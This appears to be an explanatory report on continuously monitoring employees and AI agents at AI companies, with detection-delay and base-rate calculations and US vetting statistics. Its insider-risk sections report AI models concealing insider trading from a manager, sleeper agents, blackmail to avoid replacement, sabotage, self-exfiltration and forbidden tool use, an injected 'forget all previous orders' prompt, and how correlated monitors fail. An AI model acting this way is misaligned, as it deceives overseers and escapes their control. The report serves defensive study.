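# Continuous monitoring of people and AI agents with access to powerful AI systems

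## Who has access and how they are checked

Personnel security means deciding whom an organisation can trust with sensitive access, and checking later whether that trust still holds. Traditionally, most of the effort goes into the initial decision. An investigator looks into an applicant's past, the organisation grants access, and several years may pass before anyone looks again. The approval is based on the applicant's circumstances at the time of the check, but people can later fall ill, run up debts, come to resent their employer, or meet somebody who offers them money.

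AI agents now raise the same difficulty. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with its own permissions. Companies that build powerful AI systems give agents much of the access their engineers have. An agent that passed its tests in March may be running on an updated model with rewritten instructions by June. Continuous monitoring means continuing to check both people and agents after they are approved.

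### What there is to reach

An AI company's most valuable single asset is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and RAND, a US research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would gain an almost unrestrained ability to abuse it. Access covers much more than weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists training infrastructure, security controls, private code and the systems that run safety tests, all of which employees and internal models can often reach.

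Staff also use models that the public has not seen. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some insiders work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Delaney and colleagues sort the possible damage into sabotage of the company's own research (including the training of later models), direct misuse of a model, such as for a cyberattack, and theft of model weights.

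Know-how is harder to secure than model weights because engineers still remember it after an administrator revokes their access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes techniques that are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and that can leak in a conversation. These techniques are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

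The people with this access include operators, meaning employees or contractors who build, run, secure or direct a powerful AI system. Outside evaluators also have some access, and Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* says the field has no common framework for granting or revoking it. Job titles are a poor guide to who can see what. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

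### Malice, error, illness and pressure

An insider is a person or AI agent that has legitimate access and could misuse it, deliberately or not. Some writers use the word only for the few who betray trust, but the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) widened its official definition in 2023 to include the whole workforce. The wider definition is useful because an organisation can consider what insiders could do before any of them has done anything wrong.

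INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security sector, distinguishes three causes of insider harm: deliberate acts, accidental mistakes and stolen credentials, where an outsider uses the access of an employee who may not know about it. A fourth cause is instability, meaning a change in a person's health, circumstances or judgement that makes them unreliable in a sensitive role. Someone having a breakdown may intend no harm, and the sensible response (leave, treatment or lighter duties) is very different from a theft investigation.

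Employees also face pressure from outsiders. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. Company leaders have also warned staff about offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction. The companies are worried enough that they now recruit from US intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

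Most of these causes have some counterpart in AI agents. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them or steal their credentials. The closest counterpart to malice is misalignment, in which an agent pursues goals or uses methods that its developer or user did not intend. Illness has no real counterpart, although an agent's behaviour can change for the worse.

### Measures before and after trust

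The fullest attempt to put people and AI agents into one scheme is *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), written by a former head of the UK's protective security authority and a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. It divides defences by when they apply. Pre-trust measures apply before the organisation grants access. For a person, these are checks on identity documents, criminal records and work history. For an AI system, Martin and Mercer suggest tests of honesty and competence and a model card, which is the developer's published description of the model and which they compare to a CV. In-trust measures apply afterwards and include confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague and software that looks for odd behaviour on the network. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both kinds of measure.

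They also describe insiders along five dimensions, drawn from known human cases:

- Intention, or how far the insider acts deliberately. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online news outlets, one of several cases that Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) collect in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. On the AI side, researchers had a language model trade shares and passed it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and kept the real reason out of its reports to its manager. Martin and Mercer doubt that this was deceit in the human sense, since the model had the goal of making money and the manager's disapproval had no bearing on that goal.
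- Outside influence. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in October 2026 with planting a recorder in a conference room, and NDTV reports that a Saudi royal in regular contact with him had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer disputes the picture, and the charge does not accuse him of acting as a foreign agent. With an AI agent, a line of text may be enough: Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, an earlier version of their article, imagine an injected instruction to forget all previous orders and hand over senior managers' salaries.
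- Covertness. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence to an adversary state and hid it for decades. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", language models with covertly malicious behaviour that later safety training failed to remove.
- Timing, meaning when the propensity to do harm first appears. A loyal employee can become disaffected years into the job. An agent can suffer from "prompt-rot", where well-meaning developers keep adjusting its instructions until it behaves differently.
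- Access, or how much harm the insider could do without obtaining anything further. Terry Childs was San Francisco's principal network engineer when he denied the city control over parts of its own network. An agent might tell a manager that it cannot finish a task without wider permissions.

The choice between one check and repeated checks depends mostly on when insiders become hostile. Martin and Mercer state that most known human insiders became active only after joining, and that fewer people join with hostile plans already made. If so, even a perfect check when people join would miss most cases.

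Martin and Mercer give no figure for the claim, which rests on known cases, and they say the best insiders may never be discovered. Screening also skews the count, because infiltrators rejected during vetting never become insiders. The pattern is therefore a good reason to keep checking people after recruitment, but only a weak reason to cut back on screening. Nobody has a comparable count for AI systems, and Martin and Mercer say only that an agent could go wrong before or after deployment.

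### Screening, vetting and monitoring

People often mean different things by "continuous monitoring". Periodic screening is a check before access, repeated at fixed intervals, often of five or ten years. Paul Martin's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (RUSI, 2025) notes that in the UK, a Security Clearance needs formal review only after ten years, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, can run for seven. Backlogs lengthen both intervals. The reviews rely heavily on official records, and a clean record shows only that nobody had recorded anything bad by the date of the review.

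Continuous vetting runs the record checks automatically and continuously, so it flags an arrest or a large new debt soon after it enters a database. The US government has been moving its cleared workforce to this system. It shortens the time between checks but relies on the same kinds of records as before, so it does not flag a resentful employee who has no debts or arrests.

In behavioural monitoring, colleagues or software observe what a person or agent does at work. One common type of software learns each user's usual activity and flags departures from it; another watches for sensitive files leaving the network. Martin thinks such tools can be quite effective against clear breaches of rules. They cannot detect what happens offline, where colleagues and managers are often the best or only people to notice a problem. He is more critical of early warning signs, and thinks some published lists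 of suspicious behaviours are based on little more than guesswork.

Continuous vetting might be the only check that flags an engineer who has gambling debts but has not yet touched a file, while only behavioural monitoring would flag one with clean finances who copies code at midnight.

For AI agents, testing before deployment and again for each new version takes the place of periodic screening, and a log of an agent's actions supports behavioural monitoring much as a log of a person's does. Continuous vetting has almost no records to check, because an agent has no life outside work that would generate them. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could one day keep a register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which would provide some of the missing records. Until then, evidence that record checks catch unreliable people is of very little use in judging whether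 they would work for agents.

It is hard to establish from outside how much of this AI companies already do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for technical know-how. Formal insider-threat programmes start at level three, and vetting to government standards is included only in the top two levels, which some companies might not be able to reach without government help. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, want US companies to vet staff according to risk so that they can keep hiring researchers from abroad. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their vetting processes, security violations and insider-risk statistics to regulators in a confidential annex, since a public account of the defences could help a malicious employee get round them.

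### The proposal to treat AI models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should extend its insider-risk programmes to the AI models it deploys in high-stakes work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, a US advocacy group, published their memorandum in June 2026.

They begin from the official US definition of the insider threat, in which an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that harms national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Much of the argument depends on the word "unwittingly". If harm through carelessness counts, we can ask whether a model poses an insider risk without first settling whether it can intend anything.

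On access, the memorandum reports that the Department of War has put AI models on classified networks. The department's GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users, whose agents may work with its most sensitive unclassified data. On harm, the memorandum cites experiments in which models blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, or covertly used forbidden tools. It concedes that behaviour in a contrived test does not show how a model will behave in deployment.

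Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so insider-threat programmes may not cover AI models. The paper calls for, at a minimum, adversarial tests of each model in the setting where it will work, continuous monitoring that can report and block harmful actions, and control measures that limit the damage when tests and monitoring both fail. It also recommends that agencies define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access.

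This is a convincing argument about coverage. If a programme's rules mention only people, nobody has a clear duty to review what a model did with its permissions. Delaney and colleagues note that the security provisions of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already call for companies that sign it to guard against insider threats, including sabotage and self-exfiltration by models.

The memorandum overstates the similarity, however, when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A person and an AI model can both fit the definition of an insider and still need different defences. The memorandum's measures for people are common guidelines for judging who may have clearance, continuous vetting, early contact with individuals who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, and monitoring of activity on classified networks. Only the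 monitoring can be applied to an AI agent with little change. The memorandum also credits the government with having dealt successfully with human insiders, whereas Martin, who used to run the British equivalent, thinks that some customary practices in the field have remarkably little evidence behind them.

### How far the analogy holds

The comparison between people and AI agents holds best for access. A stolen permission does the same damage whoever uses it, and the old remedies make sense for both: give each insider only the permissions a task requires, revoke them when the task ends, and keep a log. Martin and Mercer expect privilege creep, the gradual build-up of permissions, in agents as much as in people. The comparison also holds for the central point about time, which is that both people and agents change after they are approved.

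Deterrence does not carry over well from people to AI agents. A person thinking about stealing model weights risks losing a job and a reputation, and possibly going to prison. An agent has no career to lose and no debts that a foreign service could exploit, and it is unclear whether anyone can hold it accountable in a meaningful sense. Threatening to remove an agent might even make matters worse. Martin and Mercer cite a test in which a model blackmailed its user rather than accept being replaced. The test was contrived and left the model no ethical way out, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no support to the idea that agents behave better under threat. Martin and Mercer would instead aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an agent.

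Copies of one model are a larger problem, because a company may run thousands of them, all with the same weights and therefore the same flaws. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), a Google DeepMind document, puts insider threats at under 0.1% of human employees but allows that nearly all internally deployed agents could be threats. Under a rule that a second party must approve any export of weights, a dishonest engineer has roughly a one in a thousand chance of drawing a dishonest approver if one employee in a thousand is a threat and the threats are not working together. If the engineer and the approver are both copies of one flawed model, the second check may add almost nothing. Having models from different vendors check each other's output, as Martin and Mercer suggest, is a partial answer, provided that the models do not share the flaw.

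Shared weights also have an advantage, because investigators who find a flaw in one copy learn something about every other copy. An employee's misconduct is less informative about their colleagues. The inference has limits, though, since a malicious instruction hidden in a document may corrupt only the instance that read it.

Agents are plainly easier to test than people. An employer cannot put an engineer through a thousand slight variations of the same temptation, and the engineer would soon notice the attempt. Testers can do this with a model overnight. Martin and Mercer describe language models as "endlessly patient" and well suited to such work. But a model may behave well in tests and differently in use. Delaney and colleagues count this among the main forms of AI misbehaviour, and the sleeper agents show that researchers can build such a model on purpose. Test results also go out of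 date. Martin and Mercer worry that an upgrade to a deployed system may receive less scrutiny than the original did, so that a lightly tested model replaces a thoroughly tested one without anybody deciding that it should.

Whether AI agents have motives remains open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that, without motivation, the dangers of a scheming AI may not materialise. Pistillo and colleagues' case holds either way, because unwitting harm is enough to support it. But the answer affects what monitors should look for, since an agent pursuing its own goal may try to keep its harmful actions out of the log, while a careless agent would leave them there.

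The analogy can also lead organisations to run separate programmes for staff and software. The same 2026 study compared a safety argument for AI, written as a research exercise, with NPSA's guidance on human insiders. The researchers were surprised to find that the safety argument omitted the possibility that an AI might influence or train a malicious employee, or open the company's systems to an outsider. People and agents can do harm together, knowingly or not. According to a court filing that NDTV cites, Alfozan used an AI tool built for OpenAI employees to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Monitoring only the tool would have shown it answering a question from an authorised member of staff.

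## What probability theory says about rare threats and repeated checks

An organisation that repeatedly checks its insiders hopes to find the harmful ones sooner, but it will also suspect more of the harmless ones. Short formulas give the size of both effects. The inputs in the worked examples are illustrative, because no organisation knows the true share of threats among its insiders. A company with better figures can use them in the same formulas.

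### The delay before a check catches someone

Suppose an employee turns against the company at a random moment between two checks that are T years apart. The next check is half an interval away on average, so the wait for it is T/2. If each check catches the person with probability s, some checks will miss, and every miss adds another T years. The mean number of misses before the first success is (1−s)/s, which is one miss if s is 0.5 and nine if s is 0.1. The mean time undetected is therefore:

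T/2 + T(1−s)/s

Engineers use the same result to monitor production lines. *Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023), a set of teaching slides from the University of São Paulo, gives the mean time from a fault to its alarm as h/power − h/2, where h is the sampling interval and "power" is the chance that one sample reveals the fault. This formula is algebraically equal to the earlier one.

| Check | Chance of catching the person each time | Mean time undetected |
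|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 100% | 2.5 years |
| Every 5 years | 50% | 7.5 years |
| Every month | 5% | 1.6 years |
| Every day | 1% | about 100 days |

A weak check can work better than a strong one if it runs more often. A monthly check needs only about a 3.3% chance of detecting a threat each time to match a perfect review every five years, and a daily check needs only about one chance in 900. This is the best argument for continuous monitoring, and it doesn't depend on having a very accurate detector.

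Even with a mean of 100 days, one insider in twenty would still be undetected by the daily monitor after about 300 days. A monitor with a 1% daily chance of noticing will almost always be too late to stop a quick crime, such as copying the model weights in an afternoon, so the company has to rely on limits that prevent the copying. Shorter delays help most when harm builds up over months or years, as in espionage, or when the check picks up warning signs before the person has done anything.

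The formula also assumes that s is the same for everyone. Suppose half of the insiders are careless and half are careful, and each five-yearly check catches 90% of the careless and 10% of the careful. The average detection rate is still 50%, but the mean delay is about 3 years for the careless and 47.5 years for the careful. The mean across both groups is about 25 years, more than three times the 7.5 years in the table. The first check removes most of the careless insiders, so the next one catches only 18% of those who remain. A detection rate measured on people who have already been caught will therefore overstate how well repeated checks work.

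### More frequent checks of uninformative data

If s is zero, the formula gives an infinite delay at any checking interval. For example, someone paid in cash to pass on what he remembers from meetings may leave no trace in arrest records or debt registers. In that case, searching them daily is no more likely to catch him than searching them every ten years.

The statistical theory of change detection makes this exact. It describes how soon an alarm can go off after a stream of observations changes pattern at an unknown moment, if the alarm must not go off too often before the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this trade-off between speed and false alarms depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the observations look before and after the change and is zero if they look the same.

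*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a lower limit on the delay before any method detects a change in behaviour. When false alarms are rare, the delay cannot be much shorter than log γ / I, where γ is the mean time between false alarms and I is the information in each observation that separates changed from normal behaviour. Suppose each day of an insider's activity carries 0.1 units of this information and the company accepts one false alarm per employee every 1,000 days. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the delay is at least about 69 days. If the insider's behaviour is ten times harder to tell from normal work, the limit rises to about 690 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 23 days at the original level of information.

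So a company should usually collect more revealing data rather than read the same logs twice as often. Splitting a day's log into 24 hourly pieces adds no information, although the alarm may come a few hours earlier.

In a company of 5,000 people, one false alarm per employee every 1,000 days means five false alarms a day. A company might instead want to cap the chance that it ever wrongly flags a given person during their career. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that the minimum detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the period covered, so a company that monitors for longer must wait for more evidence before raising an alarm.

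### False alarms among 5,000 staff

In a company with 5,000 staff, five of whom are threats, the base rate (the share of people watched who are threats) is 0.1%. Google DeepMind's roadmap gives that figure as the ceiling for human employees. If a check catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people (its false-positive rate), it flags four of the five threats and about 50 of the 4,995 harmless people.

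Bayes' rule turns these rates into the probability that a flagged person is a threat. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, it is:

bd / (bd + (1−b)f)

In the example this is about 7%, so about 13 out of 14 flagged employees are harmless. People tend to find this surprising because they take a 1% false positive rate to mean that a flag is 99% reliable. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

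Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Catching all five threats would raise the figure only to 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 14%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins. Its example was a small site that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would have stopped paying attention at that rate. He says his inputs were assumptions too, but the risk that staff learn to ignore alarms is serious because it lowers the actual detection rate below what the company thinks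 it is.

Suppose the company runs its check every month instead of once a year. The chance of catching a threat within the year stays at 80%, or about 12.5% per month, and the false-positive rate stays at 1% per check. If errors are independent from month to month, a harmless person has an 88.6% chance (0.99^12) of getting through the year without a flag. The monthly checks would flag the other 11.4% of harmless staff, about 570 people, compared with 50 for the annual check, while catching the same four threats. After five years, they would have flagged 45% of the harmless staff at least once.

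The company gains little by checking monthly instead of annually. By the delay formula, an annual check that catches 80% has a mean delay of nine months, and the monthly version reduces it to about seven and a half months. To keep the number of harmless people flagged at 50 a year, the monthly check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. A company that makes its checks more frequent without making each one more specific mostly adds investigations. The same problem occurs in production engineering. In Ho's example, sampling every half hour instead of every hour halves the time between false alarms from 370 hours to 185.

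If the errors are not independent, fewer different people are wrongly flagged over the year. An engineer who works odd hours may trigger the same alert every month, and in the extreme case the same 50 people would be flagged twelve times each. That is cheaper for the company if it keeps a record of having cleared them, but much worse for those 50 people.

Rechecking the same people is also a poor way to search. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a population with one wrongdoer and a screener who picks people at random to inspect and keeps no record of whom he has inspected. Picking people in proportion to how suspicious they are takes as many inspections on average as ignoring suspicion altogether, because the screener keeps returning to the same innocent suspects. The best rule is to pick them in proportion to the square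 root of suspicion. With 1,000 staff, ten of whom carry half of the total suspicion, the square-root rule needs about 600 inspections on average, while the other two need 1,000. A company that keeps good records can do better by working down a list. But if inspections can miss wrongdoing, the company will need to recheck people, and Press finds that those whose wrongdoing is harder to spot should then get more of the inspections.

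### Waiting for more evidence

Most security teams do not act on a single odd event. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this for honeypots, which are decoy files or controls that nobody needs for their job. A harmless employee may open one by accident, so the organisation flags a person only after two or three contacts. The model gives harmless and malicious insiders different rates of contact and distinguishes first visits to a decoy from repeat visits.

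A simplified calculation, which assumes that malicious and harmless insiders each touch decoys at a constant rate, shows why the length of monitoring matters. Suppose a malicious insider touches a decoy three times a year on average and a harmless one once in ten years. Flagging people at the first touch catches 95% of malicious insiders within a year, but also flags 9.5% of harmless staff. Waiting for two touches catches 80% and flags only about 0.5% of harmless staff, which is a much better trade-off. But if the company never resets the count, the share of harmless staff with at least two touches grows to 9% after five years. Old touches therefore need to expire, or harmless staff will be more likely to be flagged the longer they stay.

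Mehrani and colleagues find that a higher threshold reduces false accusations if everything else stays fixed, but this advantage can disappear when an organisation has to put out more decoys or watch for longer to catch the same share of malicious insiders. They also find that when undetected harm is much worse than a false accusation, acting on the first contact can be the best policy. Whether that holds at an AI company depends on the action taken, since one odd event can justify pausing a download for an hour but not suspending an engineer.

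### The polygraph example

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science behind the lie-detector tests that US agencies give their employees. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That was more than it expected any real polygraph test to achieve. The examiner can set the test to be suspicious or lenient:

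| Setting | Result | Spies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch about 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to reduce false positives | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

On the suspicious setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy caught. On the lenient setting, the test classifies over 99.5% of people correctly but lets eight of the ten spies through, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test when threats are rare. Passing on the lenient setting provides almost no reassurance, because it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.8 in 1,000. The National Research Council nevertheless found a widespread belief among officials that passing clears a person of suspicion.

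The base rate matters far more than the quality of the test. By Bayes' rule, the number of false flags for each true one is (1−b)/b × f/d, where b is the base rate, f is the false positive rate and d is the detection rate. The factor (1−b)/b is 1 if half of those tested are guilty and 999 if one in a thousand is, so the same test can be useful to a detective with a short list of suspects and nearly useless for screening a whole workforce. In a group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the test would be guilty.

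The National Research Council points out that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives without making any individual positive more believable. A positive becomes more believable only if the smaller group has a higher base rate, as it might if the company tests people who have already broken an access rule. The base rate also depends on what counts as a threat. Careless disclosure to a partner is probably far more common than espionage, so a check that is useless for finding spies could work tolerably well for finding leaks.

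The delay formula also implies that a spy tested every five years on the lenient setting would go undetected for 22.5 years on average. The National Research Council similarly concludes that three tests in 15 years would probably not have caught Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who hid his spying for decades, before he had done considerable damage.

The table's figures are calculated rather than taken from a trial. The National Research Council chose the accuracy of 0.90 for illustration, and the split between the cells depends on a statistical model chosen for convenience. The Council's evidence on real polygraph accuracy came from 57 studies, typically of mock crimes, and it thought their quality fell far short of what was desirable. It warns against taking the exact numbers literally but expects their orders of magnitude to hold. It also acknowledges that the polygraph may deter some spies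 and lead others to confess, which a table of hits and misses would not show.

### Agent sessions and a second filter

AI agents produce far more events than people do. Suppose ten of 10 million agent sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag nine harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be real, even though the monitor's false positive rate is a tenth of the staff check's, because the base rate is much lower, at one in a million. Reviewing the flags at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours.

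The usual remedy is to pass the flagged sessions to a second filter. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps on average 8.1 of the nine harmful sessions and about ten of the 10,000 harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then correct, and overall detection falls only from 90% to 81%. Doctors do this when they follow a mammogram with a biopsy. The National Research Council calls this serial testing and contrasts it with parallel testing, where a positive result on any one test makes the overall result positive. With the same two filters, parallel testing would catch 99% of harmful sessions and produce about 20,000 false flags.

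Almost all of the benefit depends on the filters making independent errors. Two filters with a correlation of just 0.1 between their false positives would leave about 1,000 harmless sessions flagged instead of ten, and a correlation of 0.77 would leave about 7,700. False positives are so rare that independent filters would seldom flag the same harmless session by chance, so even a slight shared tendency to misread the same sessions adds far more false positives than chance does.

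Real language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Two closely related models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

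The same pattern appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found that their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions.

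None of these studies asked models to spot harmful sessions, so their figures cannot be used directly in the filter calculation. The comparison with random guessing also exaggerates the problem somewhat, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But it would be reckless to assume that two language models make errors independently until someone has tested this on the task in question, even if the models come from different vendors.

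A better second filter uses different information from the first. If the first filter is a review of the agent's log, the second could be to ask the employee named in the log whether he authorised the transfer. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer also helps. The National Research Council says that polygraph examiners who saw each other's scores would agree more often but would probably be less accurate. The Council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph to use as a second stage, so the only option left was a full investigation of everyone who failed.

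### People who adapt and copies that share a flaw

Repeated checks of one person are not independent either, because the person can learn how to evade them. Someone who knows the date of the next review can start the day after the last one and have five years before the next, twice the average in the formula. An insider who discovers which downloads raise an alert will make smaller ones. The National Research Council has the same concern about the polygraph, because people can deliberately alter the responses it measures, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to practise. A method that beats a check once will probably work again, so twelve monthly checks may detect little more than one would. Irregular timing and occasional changes to the method of checking restore some of the independence.

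With AI agents, the problem is shared weights. Kim and colleagues cite work in which a single model's outputs remained similar across repeated runs, even when the prompt or randomness setting was changed. A monitor built on the agent's own weights may therefore make the same mistake each time, even if it is run five times.

A company can also use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a confirmed case in one copy should raise its suspicion of the others. Suppose that stray causes, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, make one session in a million harmful. The company also sees a 1% chance that the weights contain a flaw that would make one session in 10,000 harmful in every copy. A reviewer then opens one session at random and confirms that it was harmful. The flaw would make this finding about a hundred times more likely, which roughly offsets its low initial probability, so the probability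 of a shared flaw rises from 1% to about 50%. The chance that any other session is harmful rises from about 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

How the reviewer found the case matters. If the company had searched all 10 million sessions with the 90% monitor, a flaw of this kind should have produced about 900 confirmed cases. Finding only nine would be strong evidence against such a flaw, though one whose trigger has not yet come up in any session would still be possible.

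## Government records: from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The United States government has largely replaced reinvestigations of its staff every five or ten years with automated checks of their records. The reform, called Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018, and the officials in charge publish figures on it every quarter. The figures are good evidence of how far the change has gone, but they give little indication of whether it catches more people who turn against their employer.

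### Reviews every five or ten years

Someone who needs a US security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against government guidelines on 13 subjects, including foreign influence, money problems and alcohol.

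Under the old system, people with a Top Secret clearance went through a similar investigation every five years, and people with a Secret clearance every ten. In between, the government relied on them to report their own arrests and foreign contacts, and on colleagues to report anything worrying. An employee who stopped paying his debts a year after a review could keep a Secret clearance for another nine years before anyone looked at his credit file.

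A backlog of cases made the wait longer. *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts it at about 725,000 in April 2018.

One advantage of reinvestigation was that, for a Top Secret clearance, an investigator talked to colleagues and neighbours, who might mention something that no database held. Continuous vetting still gathers some of this information, because staff update their questionnaire every five years and an alert can lead to interviews. But most of the routine work is now matching names against records.

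### From record check to decision

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. Its *Continuous Vetting* describes the procedure that replaced periodic reinvestigation. After an agency enrols an employee, automated checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records at any time while the employee remains eligible for access. These checks can produce seven kinds of alert: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. Agencies also use Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps an employee's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if the employee is later arrested.

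Suppose a technician with a Secret clearance is arrested for drunk driving. The arrest enters a criminal database and sets off an alert. DCSA staff decide whether the alert is valid, since the record may belong to somebody else, and whether to investigate. If they do, an investigator gathers the facts, perhaps from the police report and an interview, and an adjudicator decides what to do. DCSA may work with the technician to address the problem, for example through alcohol treatment, or it may suspend or revoke his clearance.

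These checks find only conduct that some institution has recorded. Courts record bankruptcies, lenders record missed payments and border officials record trips abroad. The checks miss cash gifts, private conversations and growing grudges because nobody records them, and heavy drinking usually enters a record only after an arrest. A debt to a foreign bank may be recorded, but probably not in a database that the US government searches. An employee who copies files leaves traces in the employer's logs. GAO lists "agency-specific data" among the inputs to continuous vetting, so an agency could supply such information, but how much this adds will depend on what each agency collects.

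### The figures for 2026

The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials responsible for the reform, rates its own progress each quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, has the latest figures:

| Quarter | Reinvestigations scheduled | All staff enrolled | Public-trust staff enrolled | Investigations pending at DCSA |
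|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 7,716 | – | – | 215,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 2,811 | – | – | 203,000 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 1,364 | 72% | 27% | 162,000 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 337 | 74% | 34% | 109,000 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 100 | 74% | 35% | 101,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 73 | 78% | 54% | 121,000 |

Reinvestigations fell by 99% in five quarters. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, but will finish those that agencies had already ordered.

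Enrolment is less complete. According to the Council, everyone in a national security post is enrolled. Those not yet enrolled are low-risk staff, who cannot join until late in fiscal 2027, and some of the people in non-sensitive public-trust posts, which carry responsibility (for tax or benefit records, say) but no access to classified information. The Council had planned to enrol everyone in public-trust posts by September 2025, but nine months later it had enrolled 54%. Because DCSA has already withdrawn the old check, the rest of this group currently have neither check, unless an exception applies or their agency had already ordered a reinvestigation.

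Some of the remaining gap may close without new enrolments. The Council has asked agencies to recount their public-trust staff after the recent cuts to the federal workforce, and it expects a lower total, which would raise the enrolled share.

GAO notes that more than 53,700 public-trust staff were enrolled in continuous vetting by March 2025, but DCSA's director confirmed that not all enrolled staff were being continuously vetted. Continuous vetting has three versions of increasing maturity, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows the national security workforce on version 1.5, with the move to 2.0 expected in fiscal 2028. In June 2026 the Council, whose officials run the programme, rated its own risk-management goal "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, mainly because these improvements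 were delayed.

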